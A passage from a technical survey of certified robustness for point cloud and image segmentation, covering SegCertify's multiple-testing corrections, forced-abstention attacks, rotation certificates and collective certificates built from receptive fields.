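Another way is to certify each point separately and report the smallest radius. A single unstable point can then reduce the radius of the whole cloud to nearly zero. Dividing $\alpha$ among the points to control their combined sampling error also means that each estimate must meet a stricter confidence level.

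Fischer and colleagues simulated both methods on 100 components, one of which was five times as error-prone as the others. The joint method failed almost as soon as the components made any errors. The separate method failed once it could no longer show that the worst component had a majority label.

SegCertify instead fixes a threshold $\tau$, at least one half and below 1, before it looks at the cloud. Its ideal version returns a point's top label if that label has probability above $\tau$, and abstains otherwise. Every labelled point then has the same radius, $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, and an unstable point costs only its own label. The algorithm estimates this ideal model in four steps:

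1. It runs the network on a first batch of noisy clouds and takes each point's most frequent label as a guess.
2. It runs the network on $m$ new noisy clouds and counts the runs $k_n$ in which point $n$ receives the guessed label. The new batch is necessary because counts that had already helped to choose the label would favour it.
3. It computes a p-value for each point, the probability of a count at least this high if the label's true probability were only $\tau$:
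$$v_n=\sum_{k=k_n}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\tau^k(1-\tau)^{m-k}.$$
4. It labels the points whose p-values are low enough and abstains on the rest.

The p-value threshold for accepting a label has to account for thousands of simultaneous tests. The Bonferroni correction accepts a label if its p-value satisfies $v_n\le\alpha/N$. At most $N$ labels can be wrongly accepted, each with probability at most $\alpha/N$, so the probability of wrongly accepting even one is at most $\alpha$.

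The Holm correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/N$, the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$, and so on up to $\alpha$, stopping at the first failure. To see why this is still safe, suppose that $u$ points should remain unlabelled. Holm can accept at most $N-u$ labels before its first mistake, so the threshold at that mistake is at most $\alpha/u$. A mistake therefore requires one of the $u$ p-values to be at most $\alpha/u$, which again has probability at most $\alpha$.

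Neither argument requires the tests to be independent, which matters because all points share the same noisy runs. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses the Bonferroni correction, which doesn't need independence, to test several classes on one input.

Holm never accepts fewer labels than Bonferroni, but the gain is small. On ShapeNet, with 1,000 runs and $\tau=0.75$, it lowered the abstention rate by about 0.2 percentage points. On Cityscapes, the largest difference was 1.7 percentage points. The gain on ShapeNet is small because both methods require nearly the same number of runs to agree. With 2,048 points and $\alpha=0.001$, Bonferroni requires agreement in 816 of 1,000 runs. If 32% of points end up unlabelled, Holm stops at a level of about $\alpha/656$, which still requires 813.

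A collective certificate can also tolerate a few errors. Fischer and colleagues describe a correction that limits the probability of more than $b$ wrongly accepted labels to $\alpha$. In a simulation with a million components, allowing just one error made it possible to certify many more components. Subtracting $b$ from the number of accepted labels then gives a sound count with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Schuchardt and colleagues classify SegCertify as a naive count. Noise that varies by region, discussed later, can improve on this.

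### How many noisy runs it takes

The cheapest point to certify is one that receives the same label in every run. If its true probability were only $\tau$, this would happen with probability $\tau^m$. The point therefore passes the strictest test when

$$\tau^m\le\frac{\alpha}{N},\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(N/\alpha)}{\ln(1/\tau)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.001$, the required number of runs is:

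| Points in the cloud | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 51 | 284 | 1,446 |
| 120,000 | 65 | 363 | 1,851 |

The larger cloud, about the size of a LiDAR scan, has 59 times as many points but needs only 28% more runs, because $N$ appears inside a logarithm. These figures come from calculations about the test rather than from an experiment on a scan. Each run also takes longer on a larger cloud.

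A point needs far more runs if its label fluctuates under noise. For example, if the label has probability 0.80 under noise and the threshold is 0.75, the point needs about 1,700 runs to have an even chance of passing the strictest test in a cloud of 2,048 points. That is over 30 times as many as a point whose label never changes. In a cloud of 120,000 points, it needs about 2,300 runs. If the probability is 0.75 or less, more runs do not help, because the ideal model also abstains. Unstable labels are therefore the main limit on smoothing, and the number of points matters much less.

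The runs are still too slow to use while driving. Massena and colleagues judge SegCertify unsuitable for systems that need an answer within a second. For images, they propose a Lipschitz network, which limits how much its outputs can change when its input changes. It was about 600 times faster than SegCertify.

### Part labels on ShapeNet

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 ShapeNet objects with 2,048 points each. They used PointNet++, a successor to PointNet that also combines features from neighbouring points, and trained it on noisy clouds. One version received only the coordinates. Another also received the surface normal at each point, a vector perpendicular to the surface. With $\sigma=0.25$, the results were:

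| τ | Radius | Coordinates only: correct | Abstained | With normals: correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.169 | 62% | 32% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 0.259 | 52% | 44% | 71% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.411 | 41% | 56% | 62% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.582 | 20% | 78% | 39% | 60% |

The first two rows used 1,000 runs and took about 54 seconds per object. The other two used 10,000 runs and took over eight minutes. Without smoothing, the same networks labelled 81% and 86% of points correctly, and networks trained without noise reached about 90%.

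Within a radius of 0.169, an attacker can move one point by 0.169, or all 2,048 points by $0.169/\sqrt{2048}$, about 0.0037 each. The noise moves each point by 0.40 on average, more than a hundred times the 0.0037, so a point can easily land on another part of the object and receive a different label.

Raising $\tau$ affects images less, because noise changes a pixel's colour but not its position. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.95 reduced accuracy from 84% to 83% on Cityscapes images at quarter resolution, compared with 62% to 41% on ShapeNet. More noise did not help either, as a network trained and smoothed with $\sigma=0.5$ labelled 47% of points correctly at a radius of 0.337, roughly what we would estimate from the table for $\sigma=0.25$ at that radius.

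Surface normals improved accuracy, but Fischer and colleagues added noise to the positions and not to the normals, so the guarantee covers only attackers who cannot alter the normals. The clean normals also give the network reliable information about the original surface in every noisy run. Leaving the normals clean is reasonable if they come from a trusted digital model. But a LiDAR sensor measures positions, and software has to estimate the normals from them, so an attacker who moves the points would also change the normals. The guarantee would hold again if the smoothed model computed the normals from the noisy positions, since the proof allows any function of the input, but much of the gain in accuracy might disappear.

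Removing the noise before segmentation is another way to stabilise labels. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) did this for images with a diffusion model in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*. On Cityscapes with $\sigma=0.5$, they reached a certified accuracy of 65%, compared with 34% for SegCertify at full resolution. Fischer and colleagues had already reached 86% at the same noise level and radius by halving the resolution, which averages out part of the noise. With $\sigma=0.25$, the diffusion model reached only 77%, compared with 88% for plain SegCertify.

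### An attacker can still cause abstention

SegCertify's central theorem is stronger than its proof supports. The theorem states that every labelled point keeps exactly the same output under all attacks within the radius $R$. The proof applies the result of Cohen and colleagues, which guarantees that the label remains the most probable one. But the model returns a label only if its probability exceeds $\tau$, and the proof doesn't show that the probability stays above that threshold.

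Let $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, and suppose a label has probability 0.80. The model returns it, with a radius of 0.169. An attack of size 0.10 can lower the probability to

$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.80)-\frac{0.10}{0.25}\Big)=\Phi(0.842-0.4)\approx0.67 .$$

The label is still the most probable, but the model now abstains. A network that assigns the label on exactly one side of the cut-off described earlier reaches this value, so the example disproves the theorem as stated. For such a network, any attack larger than 0.042 is enough to make the model abstain.

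The proof does support the weaker claim that no attack within the radius can replace a returned label with a different one, though an attack can make SegCertify abstain. This is useful in operation, when a system sees only the cloud that the attacker may have altered. Any label that SegCertify returns for that cloud was also the most probable label on the original, provided the attack stayed within the radius and the sampling made no error.

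The naive count is sound for a model that always returns the most probable label. For a model that can abstain, the count is the number of points that cannot receive a different label, but the model may still abstain on some of them.

Preventing forced abstention requires a higher threshold for certification than for answering. The following is a derivation and not a published result. If the model answers whenever a label's probability exceeds $\tau$, the label survives every attack of size up to $R$ when

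$$p>\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)+\frac{R}{\sigma}\Big).$$

For SegCertify's own radius, $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, the condition becomes $p>\Phi(2\Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. For a cloud of 2,048 points and $\alpha=0.001$, this gives:

| Answering threshold τ | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Probability needed | Runs needed if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.169 | 0.911 | 157 |
| 0.95 | 0.411 | 0.9995 | about 29,000 |
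| 0.99 | 0.582 | 0.999998 | about 9 million |

A lower answering threshold leaves a larger certified radius against abstention. If a model answers when the top label's probability exceeds 0.75 and certifies labels whose probability exceeds 0.95, its certified radius against both substitution and abstention is $0.25\,(1.645-0.674)$, or 0.243.

The ShapeNet results give a lower bound for this stronger guarantee. With coordinates only, 41% of points had a correct label with probability above 0.95, which is more than the required 0.911. So at least 41% keep a correct label at radius 0.169 without abstention, compared with 62% under the weaker guarantee, which rules out a different label but allows abstention. With clean normals, the figures are 62% and 78%.

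This still describes the ideal model, where the probabilities are known exactly. The sampled algorithm also abstains when the evidence is too weak. With 1,000 runs and a threshold of 0.75, a label at the strictest test must appear in at least 816 runs, so it needs a true probability well above 0.816 to pass reliably after an attack.

Cohen and colleagues had warned in 2019 that an attacker could force a smoothed classifier to abstain, and suggested certifying a margin between the two leading classes. Later segmentation papers still restate the overstated theorem for the abstaining model, including *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

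The harm from forced abstention depends on how the system responds. A vehicle that gets no label for a pedestrian must brake, consult another sensor or guess. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) shows that attackers can deliberately overload such a fallback. Poisoning 1% of a classifier's training data planted a hidden trigger that reduced the share of certifiable predictions by up to 95 percentage points. This attack requires access to the training process and targets classifiers that label whole images, whereas the example above only requires moving the points slightly.

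### Noise on a rotation angle

An attack that rotates the whole cloud has one parameter, so it makes sense to add noise to the angle instead of to thousands of coordinates. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the same radius formula then applies to the angle. Their theorem requires that two transformations in succession equal one transformation with the sum of their parameters:

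$$\psi_\beta\circ\psi_\gamma=\psi_{\beta+\gamma}.$$

Here $\psi_\beta$ is the transformation with parameter $\beta$. Rotations about one fixed axis satisfy this condition, since a turn of 5° followed by one of 10° is a turn of 15°. The attacker's angle then shifts the noise, and the earlier argument applies unchanged.

SegCertify uses this theorem for 3D rotations described by three angles. With $\tau=0.75$, the reported accuracy was 69% with 16% abstention at a radius of 0.085 radians (about 5°), and 61% with 26% abstention at 0.17 radians (about 10°). The network was not trained on rotated objects.

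The theorem does not support the full claim, because rotations about different axes cannot be combined by adding their angles. Take the point $(0,0,1)$. A quarter turn about the $x$-axis followed by one about the $y$-axis sends it to $(0,-1,0)$, while the opposite order sends it to $(1,0,0)$. Adding the angles gives the same sum in either order, so it cannot describe both results. In *TPC*, a smoothing framework for transformed point clouds, Chu, Li and Li (2022) point out that general rotations fail the condition and describe SegCertify as covering only rotations about a fixed axis. If the three angles are successive turns about fixed axes, the published radius still holds for attacks about the axis of the first noise rotation, because the attack angle and noise angle add only for that axis.

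For general rotations, Chu and colleagues return to adding noise to the coordinates. They choose a dense grid of rotations, certify the cloud at each one, and check that the certified radii cover the gaps between them. A rotation by $\theta$ radians moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre by at most $\theta r$. If all 2,048 points lay at distance 1, a radius of 0.169 would therefore cover a rotation of only about 0.2°, compared with 1.2° for 64 points. This method certified the correct class for 69.2% of 64-point objects under rotations of up to 10° about any axis.

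Their part segmentation experiments used only transformations whose parameters add up, on ShapeNet objects with 64 points. The table shows the share of all points with a certified correct label, alongside the DeepG3D bounds from the earlier work on bound propagation:

| Transformation | TPC | DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis, ±5° | 87.8% | 85.7% |
| Rotation about the vertical axis, ±10° | 86.1% | 84.8% |
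| Rotation about the vertical axis, ±180° | 70.8% | not reported |
| Shear (a sideways shift that grows with height), up to 0.2 | 86.1% | not reported |
| Twist (a rotation that grows with height), ±180° | 74.5% | not reported |

The lead at small angles is modest, and the DeepG3D results are certain rather than probabilistic. Chu and colleagues report 99.9% confidence but don't specify in the main text whether it applies to each point or to all 64 together. If it applies to each point, the guarantee for a whole object holds with only 93.6% confidence.

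The advantage of smoothing is clearer on larger clouds. For object classification under rotations of ±3°, TPC certified the correct class for 90.5% of 1,024-point objects, compared with 32.3% for DeepG3D. TPC's results generally improved with more points, because the network had more information and smoothing has no bounds that accumulate error.

### Coarser labels instead of none

Many unstable labels fluctuate between related classes. If a pixel is labeled "car" in half of the noisy runs and "truck" in the other half, SegCertify abstains, although "vehicle" would have fit every run. AdaptiveCertify (Anani et al.) avoids some of these abstentions by arranging the classes in a hierarchy and certifying a coarser label when a finer one is too unstable.

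The algorithm first compares the average scores of each pixel's two leading classes over a small batch of noisy images. It chooses a coarser level of the class hierarchy when the scores are closer. It then draws new noisy images, replaces each predicted class with its parent at the chosen level, and applies SegCertify's tests. The proof still holds because a network followed by a fixed relabelling is itself a network.

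Anani and colleagues reduce the credit for coarse labels, since otherwise a model could score well by labelling everything "object". With $K$ classes in total, a correct label that covers $G$ of them earns

$$\frac{\log K-\log G}{\log K}.$$

A label that names a single class scores 1. On Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, a label covering four of them would score 0.53. Certified information gain is the average of these scores over all pixels.

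On the first 100 Cityscapes images, AdaptiveCertify lowered abstention from 7.3% to 5.2% and raised the information gain from 0.89 to 0.90. On COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, abstention fell from 21.7% to 14.2%. Pixels near object borders remained the hardest. On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of them and AdaptiveCertify on 13.7%.

An attacker may still force the algorithm to abstain or change the level it chooses. For example, a "vehicle" pixel could become "car". Within the certified radius it could not become "person", because "vehicle" would still have more than half of the probability and two separate classes cannot both have a majority.

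These experiments all concern images. The idea is less useful for part segmentation, because the object's category is already known. If a point fluctuates between "seat" and "leg", the obvious common label is "chair", which adds no information. Street scenes have more useful groups, such as vehicles or people. But a point at a pedestrian's feet may fluctuate between "pedestrian" and "road", and a label covering both would not indicate whether a car should stop.

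## How much more can be proved when one attack must change every label?

Requiring the attacker to use a single altered cloud against all labels can raise the guarantee above the naive count, even without knowing which points influence which labels. One example is the piecewise count derived earlier for rotations, which is not a published result. Suppose a verifier fails for 10 of 100 labels on one half of a rotation range and for 10 others on the other half. The naive count is 80, but any single rotation leaves at least 90 labels intact. If the same 10 labels failed on both halves, both counts would be 90, so the gain comes entirely from different labels failing on each half.

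### Gains that need no locality

The linear bounds inside a verifier can give the same improvement without splitting. This too is a derivation. Substituting back from the output to the rotation angle $\theta$ gives each point $n$ and each rival class $k$ a lower bound on the margin of the form $\alpha_{n,k}\theta+\beta_{n,k}$. The label of point $n$ is safe at every angle where all its bounds are positive, so

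$$\text{labels kept}\ \ge\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_{n\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[\alpha_{n,k}\theta+\beta_{n,k}>0\ \text{ for every rival } k\big].$$

If 10 labels lose their guarantee below $-3^\circ$ and 10 others above $3^\circ$, this minimum is 90, whereas the naive count is again 80.

*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) applies similar reasoning to several images that all receive the same perturbation. If each of two images can be misclassified under some perturbation, a verifier that treats them separately cannot prove that no single perturbation fools both, even when that is true. The paper's verifier, RACoon, bounds each image's margin from below by a linear function of the shared perturbation, then searches for the perturbation that minimizes the larger of the two bounds. If the result is not negative, at least one image keeps its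 label under every allowed perturbation. Two points in one cloud pose the same problem, but Banerjee and Singh worked with separate images, not per-point labels.

The Lipschitz networks of Massena and colleagues provide a published collective count for segmentation that also needs no locality. If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ moves the whole list of output scores, over all pixels together, by at most $L\varepsilon$. Let $M_n$ be the gap between the two highest scores at pixel $n$. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other by $M_n/2$, which uses up a distance of $M_n/\sqrt2$. Different pixels have different scores, so the squared distances add up, and an attack can change a set $C$ of labels only if

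$$\sum_{n\in C}R_n^2\le\varepsilon^2,\qquad R_n=\frac{M_n}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

To find the largest possible number of changed labels, sort the pixels by $R_n$ and add up the values of $R_n^2$, smallest first, until the next one would exceed the squared budget. For example, if 100 labels each have $R_n=0.1$ and the budget is 0.5, the naive count of certified labels is 0. But each change uses 0.01 of the squared budget of 0.25, so at most 25 labels can change and at least 75 stay unchanged.

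On Cityscapes street images, Massena and colleagues proved that at least 81.8% of pixels keep a correct label at a radius of 0.1, and 77.3% at 0.17. These figures are pessimistic because they allow for any change in the scores within $L\varepsilon$, including changes that no altered image can cause.

A network with a global pooled feature would gain little from this method. Max pooling does not enlarge a change, but attaching the pooled feature to all $N$ points copies the change $N$ times, which multiplies its $\ell_2$ length by $\sqrt N$. With 2,048 points, the length grows by a factor of about 45, and the squared budget in the formula grows by a factor of 2,048. Massena and colleagues suggest tightening their bound by using receptive fields, which the methods described so far do not use.

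### Changes outside the receptive field

In their paper on graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues derive a collective certificate from receptive fields. The input consists of elements, which are nodes in a graph and would be points in a point cloud. Let $\psi_{n,m}=1$ if element $m$ can influence label $n$, and 0 otherwise. Label $n$ must be the same for any two allowed inputs that agree on every element with $\psi_{n,m}=1$.

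Take any altered input $X'$ and undo all the changes outside the field of label $n$. The result is a masked input $X''$ with

$$x''_m=\psi_{n,m}\,x'_m+(1-\psi_{n,m})\,x_m .$$

The central lemma states that if the base certificate of label $n$ covers $X''$, then the label is also unchanged on $X'$, even if $X'$ itself lies far outside the base certificate. The proof takes one line:

$$f_n(X')=f_n(X'')=f_n(X).$$

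The first equality holds because $X'$ and $X''$ agree inside the field, and the second because the base certificate covers $X''$. If an attacker changes 1,000 elements but only two of them lie in the field of label $n$, a certificate for two changes is enough to protect that label.

If an attack changes elements of only one kind, the base certificate can be summarised by $p_n$, the smallest number of changes it does not cover. A label with $p_n=3$ is safe from any two changes in its receptive field, but three might alter it. This assumes that a certificate for one budget also holds for every smaller budget.

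### Distributing the attacker's budget

The attacker now has to decide where to spend a total budget of $q$ changes. Let $b_m$ be the number of changes at element $m$, and let $t_n$ equal 1 if label $n$ counts as lost and 0 otherwise. The collective certificate is the solution of

$$\min_{b,\,t}\ |T|-\sum_{n\in T}t_n\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_m\psi_{n,m}b_m\ge p_n t_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le q,$$

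where each $b_m$ is a whole number, at least 0. The first constraint allows a label to count as lost only if its field contains at least $p_n$ changes. The second limits the total. A change counts towards every label whose field contains it, so one well-placed change can help to break hundreds of labels. In the Lipschitz count, by contrast, the attacker pays for each label separately.

Suppose a scene has four objects with 100 labels each. All the labels on an object depend on the same set of points, and the four sets do not overlap. Every label has $p_n=3$, and the attacker may change five points. The naive count is 0, because five changes exceed what any base certificate covers. But breaking the labels on one object takes three changes, and the remaining two are not enough for a second object. The integer program therefore certifies 300 labels.

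Integer programs can take a long time to solve, so Schuchardt and colleagues relax theirs to a linear program, in which $b_m$ and $t_n$ may be fractions. In the example, each change then breaks a third of an object's 100 labels. Five changes break $500/3$, or about 166.7, which leaves 233.3. The number of surviving labels must be whole, so at least 234 survive. The relaxation is sound because the attacker can still use every whole-number plan, and the extra fractional plans can only lower the result.

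| Changed points allowed | Naive count | Integer program | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 334 |
| 3 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 0 | 300 | 234 |
| 6 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 11 | 0 | 100 | 34 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of two, the relaxation does worse than the naive count because it counts two thirds of an object's labels as broken, although none can fail. Setting $t_n=0$ for every label with $p_n>q$ brings the count back to 400.

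### When the integer program is tight

The integer program is tight if its base certificates come from randomized smoothing that randomly flips a graph's binary attributes and edges. Tight means that no method can certify more labels using only the receptive fields and how often the network gives each label under noise.

Schuchardt and colleagues prove this by constructing a model that reaches the bound. They apply the attacker's best plan from the integer program to the graph. For each label the plan leaves intact, they keep the original network. For each lost label, they substitute a worst-case network that has the same receptive field and the same label frequency on the original graph, but whose smoothed label changes on the altered graph. The resulting model matches everything known about the real one and keeps exactly the certified number of labels. The real network may be far more robust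 than this worst case. The proof does not extend to the relaxation, as the gap between 300 and 234 in the example illustrates.

### Overlapping fields

The gain shrinks when objects share points in their fields. Suppose the four objects form two pairs, and the fields in each pair have at least three points in common. Three changes among the shared points now break 200 labels. The other two changes cannot break anything more, so 200 labels survive instead of 300. The example gives these results for a budget of five:

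| Fields with a shared part | Integer program | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 234 |
| Two separate pairs | 200 | 67 |
| Three of the four | 100 | 34 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the collective certificate is no better than the naive count.

One point shared between two objects' fields is enough to reduce the guarantee from 300 to 200. Breaking two objects with separate fields takes six changes, one more than the budget allows. If the fields share a point, changing it counts for both objects, so the attack needs only two more changes in each field, or five in total.

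### Limits on where the attacker can act

Few attackers can reach the whole input. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore add a variable $a_m$ that equals 1 if the attacker controls element $m$, along with the constraints

$$b_m\le a_m u_m,\qquad \sum_m a_m\le s .$$

The attacker may choose at most $s$ elements to control and make at most $u_m$ changes at element $m$. The collective program can impose these limits even if the base certificates do not include them. In one experiment on Cora-ML, a graph of scientific papers linked by citations, the base certificates covered only the total number of deleted edges. Adding a limit of one deletion per node to the collective program more than doubled the share of certified labels for a total of 1,000 deletions.

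In the four-object example, each element can be defined as the region around one object rather than as a single point. An attacker with a budget of 12 can break all 400 labels, but an attacker who can act in only one region leaves at least 300 intact, whatever the total budget.

The relaxation can lose this benefit if the limit per region, $u_m$, is too loose. With $u_m=12$, the relaxed program lets the attacker control a quarter of each region and make $12/4=3$ changes in each of the four, which breaks every label. Setting $u_m=3$ brings the relaxed result back to 300. This is safe here because further changes in the same region break no additional labels.

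Attacks may also mix several kinds of change. The program then replaces the single number $p_n$ with a list, for each label, of the smallest combinations its certificate does not cover, such as three additions, or one addition and one deletion. A label counts as lost only if its field contains at least as many changes of each kind as some combination on its list.

### What the graph experiments found

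In all of that paper's experiments, the task was to label each node in a graph. The main datasets were citation graphs in which every node has a list of binary attributes. Schuchardt and colleagues trained networks on 20 labelled nodes per class, validated them on another 20 per class, and certified the remaining nodes. They repeated each experiment five times. The networks had two layers, so each label depended only on nodes within two links.

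They summarised the results as an average certifiable radius. If $\omega(r)$ is the share of labels certified against $r$ changes anywhere in the graph, the average is

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r\omega(r)} .$$

If every label withstood 10 changes and none withstood 11, $\bar r$ would be 5, so $\bar r$ is not the number of changes a typical label withstands.

| Graph and attack | Naive count | Collective certificate | Time per certificate |
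|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, attribute deletions | 7.18 | 351.73 | 0.29 s |
| Reuters, attribute deletions | 6.54 | 265.62 | 0.105 s |
| WebKB, attribute deletions | 8.08 | 309.32 | 0.116 s |
| Citeseer, attribute additions | 17.12 | 971.36 | 0.39 s |

The three deletion results used randomized smoothing for the base certificates. For additions, the base certificate was deterministic, based on convex relaxations of the network's layers, and allowed at most 21 additions per node. Both kinds of base certificate led to large gains, which fits the lemma, since it applies however the base certificates are obtained.

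Citeseer has 2,110 nodes, and most of them are far apart. As with the four objects, an attacker who wants to change many labels must make changes in many separate neighbourhoods. The naive count treats every change as though it fell in all of them. Collective results therefore depend on the structure of the graph as well as the strength of the base certificates. PubMed had the highest collective results of the three citation graphs, although Cora-ML had the highest naive ones.

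Running time rose with graph size, to 2 seconds for Cora-ML and 336 seconds for PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes. These times cover only the relaxed program, not the base certificates, which took about a million noisy runs in the smoothing experiments. The integer program took up to 94 hours for a single certificate on Cora-ML, and Schuchardt and colleagues could compare the two versions only for budgets of up to about a dozen changes. Within that range, the relaxation lowered the certified share by at most about 4%. This loss is much smaller than in the four-object example, where 100 labels share the same field and threshold.

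The collective certificate's gain was smaller but still substantial when the attack could make two kinds of change. On Cora-ML, with both attribute and edge deletions allowed, the naive count certified half of the labels against up to 6 attribute deletions, and the collective certificate did so against up to 39. Each certificate took 107 seconds.

### What carries over to point clouds

The lemma and the integer program also apply to inputs that are not graphs, as long as the receptive fields remain valid under every allowed alteration and the base certificates cover the masked inputs. The size of the gains on graphs does not carry over to these inputs, because it depends on how the fields overlap and how the threat model limits the attacker.

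The following comparison is a derivation. Suppose a cloud contains $k$ objects with separate fields. On its own, each label withstands fewer than $p$ changed points, or movements smaller than $r$. The table shows how large a budget can be before the guarantee falls to zero:

| Budget | Naive count reaches zero at | Collective certificate reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed points | $p$ | $kp$ |
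| $\ell_2$ distance | $r$ | $\sqrt k\,r$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ distance | $r$ | $r$ |

The gain is smaller under an $\ell_2$ budget than under a limit on the number of changed points, because squared distances add up. To attack four objects instead of one, the attacker needs four times as many changed points but only twice the $\ell_2$ distance. Under $\ell_\infty$ there is no gain, since the attacker can use the full budget on every coordinate and attack all the objects at once.

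The lemma does not apply to rotations. Undoing a rotation outside one label's receptive field leaves a partly rotated cloud. This is not a rotation of the original, so a certificate for rotations does not cover it. The gain for rotations has to come from the attacker having to use one angle for all labels, as in the example with 80 and 90 labels.

The closest published test for dense labels used photographs. Schuchardt and colleagues, in their work on localized smoothing, modified an image segmentation network to divide each picture into four cells and label each cell with the other three blanked out, so the four receptive fields could not overlap. On 100 Pascal-VOC images, the collective certificate achieved a larger average certified radius than SegCertify at the same mIoU. Both methods used the modified network, so the comparison does not show how much the blanking reduced accuracy.

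Randomized smoothing can enlarge the receptive fields in a point cloud. Gaussian noise on the coordinates has a small probability of bringing any two points close together, so a smoothed network that uses only nearby points may have no strict limit on its receptive fields. The graph experiments avoided this because the noise flipped attributes or deleted edges but never added an edge, so no node could gain new neighbours.

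### When the attacker can extend a field

The method's main limitation, as Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge, is that an attacker may be able to change the receptive fields. The proof must then use the union of all the fields the attacker can produce, so the indicator $\psi_{n,m}$ must be 1 whenever element $m$ can influence label $n$ on at least one allowed input.

That union can be far larger than any single field. In the two-layer graph networks, an attacker who can add edges can connect any two nodes, so the union contains the whole graph and the certificate falls back to the naive count. Point networks that choose each point's neighbours by distance have a similar weakness, because added or moved points can change which points are neighbours. In deep networks, a single field may cover the whole input even without an attack. According to the work on localized smoothing, each label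 in a six-layer network depends on most or all of the Citeseer graph.

Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, got around this for attackers who add new nodes with a limited number of edges. They use randomized smoothing with noise that deletes nodes and edges. An added node can influence a label in a given run only if at least one path between the two survives the deletions. Counting the possible paths gives an upper bound on the probability that one survives. The label is safe if that bound is below half the gap in frequency between its two most common classes. A relaxed linear program then distributes the added edges among the targets, much as the earlier program distributes changes.

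On Citeseer, Lai and colleagues chose 100 correctly labelled nodes as targets and allowed each added node up to four edges. With 140 added nodes, the collective certificate protected 81.2% of the targets and separate certificates protected none. With 20 added nodes, the separate certificates protected all the targets, but the relaxed collective certificate protected only 97%, the same kind of loss as in the four-object example with a budget of two. Lai and colleagues recommend computing both, which adds little work because both certificates use the same noisy runs.

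## Which parts of a scan can influence one point's label?

Schuchardt and colleagues require the receptive fields in a collective certificate to stay valid under every allowed alteration. In a point cloud network, the method for selecting each point's neighbours therefore matters as much as the size of the filters. Some common methods use the whole scan, so adding a point at one end of a street can change neighbourhoods at the other end.

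### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

The receptive field defined earlier is also called the theoretical receptive field. The effective receptive field is the smaller part of it that noticeably influences the output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effective field with gradients, which show how the output changes when an input pixel changes very slightly.

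In a plain stack of $n$ convolution layers with evenly weighted kernels of width $k$, the theoretical field is $n(k-1)+1$ pixels wide. The influence inside it roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$. Quadrupling the number of layers therefore makes the theoretical field about four times as wide, but the effective field only twice as wide. One network that Luo and colleagues trained on street images had a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and 150 after, when it covered 7% of the theoretical area.

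A proof has to use the theoretical receptive field, because gradients describe only tiny changes and an attacker may make large ones. For example, the maximum of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.9, and its gradient with respect to the smaller number is zero. Raising the smaller number to 1 still changes the result. An attacker may also add a point, which has no position in the original scan at which to compute a gradient.

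### From filter sizes to metres

For networks built from convolutions, the theoretical width follows from the kernel sizes and strides. The stride is the number of cells a kernel moves at each step, and a stride of 2 halves the resolution. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width in input cells as

$$r_0=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i ,$$

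where layer $l$ has kernel size $k_l$ and stride $s_l$. If several paths lead from the input to the output, the widest one counts, provided that all paths are centred on the same place.

*3D Semantic Segmentation with Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks* (Graham, Engelcke and van der Maaten, 2017) describes a network to which the formula applies. The network divides space into small cubes called voxels and computes features only for the occupied ones. Each residual block contains two convolutions of size 3, and a convolution of size 2 with stride 2 halves the resolution between levels. A U-Net version then returns to full resolution through a second series of levels.

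The width also depends on the number of levels and the voxel size. As an illustration, take four halvings, one residual block per level in each direction, and voxels of 5 cm. At level $j$, where $j=0$ is full resolution, a block adds $4\cdot2^j$ voxels to the width and a halving adds $2^j$. The path down to the coarsest level gives

$$1+4(1+2+4+8+16)+(1+2+4+8)=140 .$$

The decoder blocks let each label depend on up to five neighbouring coarse cells along each axis instead of one. These cells are 16 voxels apart, so the receptive field becomes $4\times16=64$ voxels wider along each axis.

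So the field is at most 204 voxels wide, or 10.2 metres. It can be off-centre from the labelled point, so two points can be just under 5.4 metres apart along any axis and still influence each other. A fifth halving would roughly double the width to 412 voxels, or 20.6 metres.

This calculation assumes that the grid stays fixed and that nothing else in the network uses the whole scan. Batch normalisation, which rescales features, meets the second condition only if it uses stored averages. During training it computes averages from the current input, so the receptive field covers the whole input.

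Except for a theorem about PointNet, the following statements about added and deleted points are derivations from the published designs, not published results.

### Features and scales that use the whole scan

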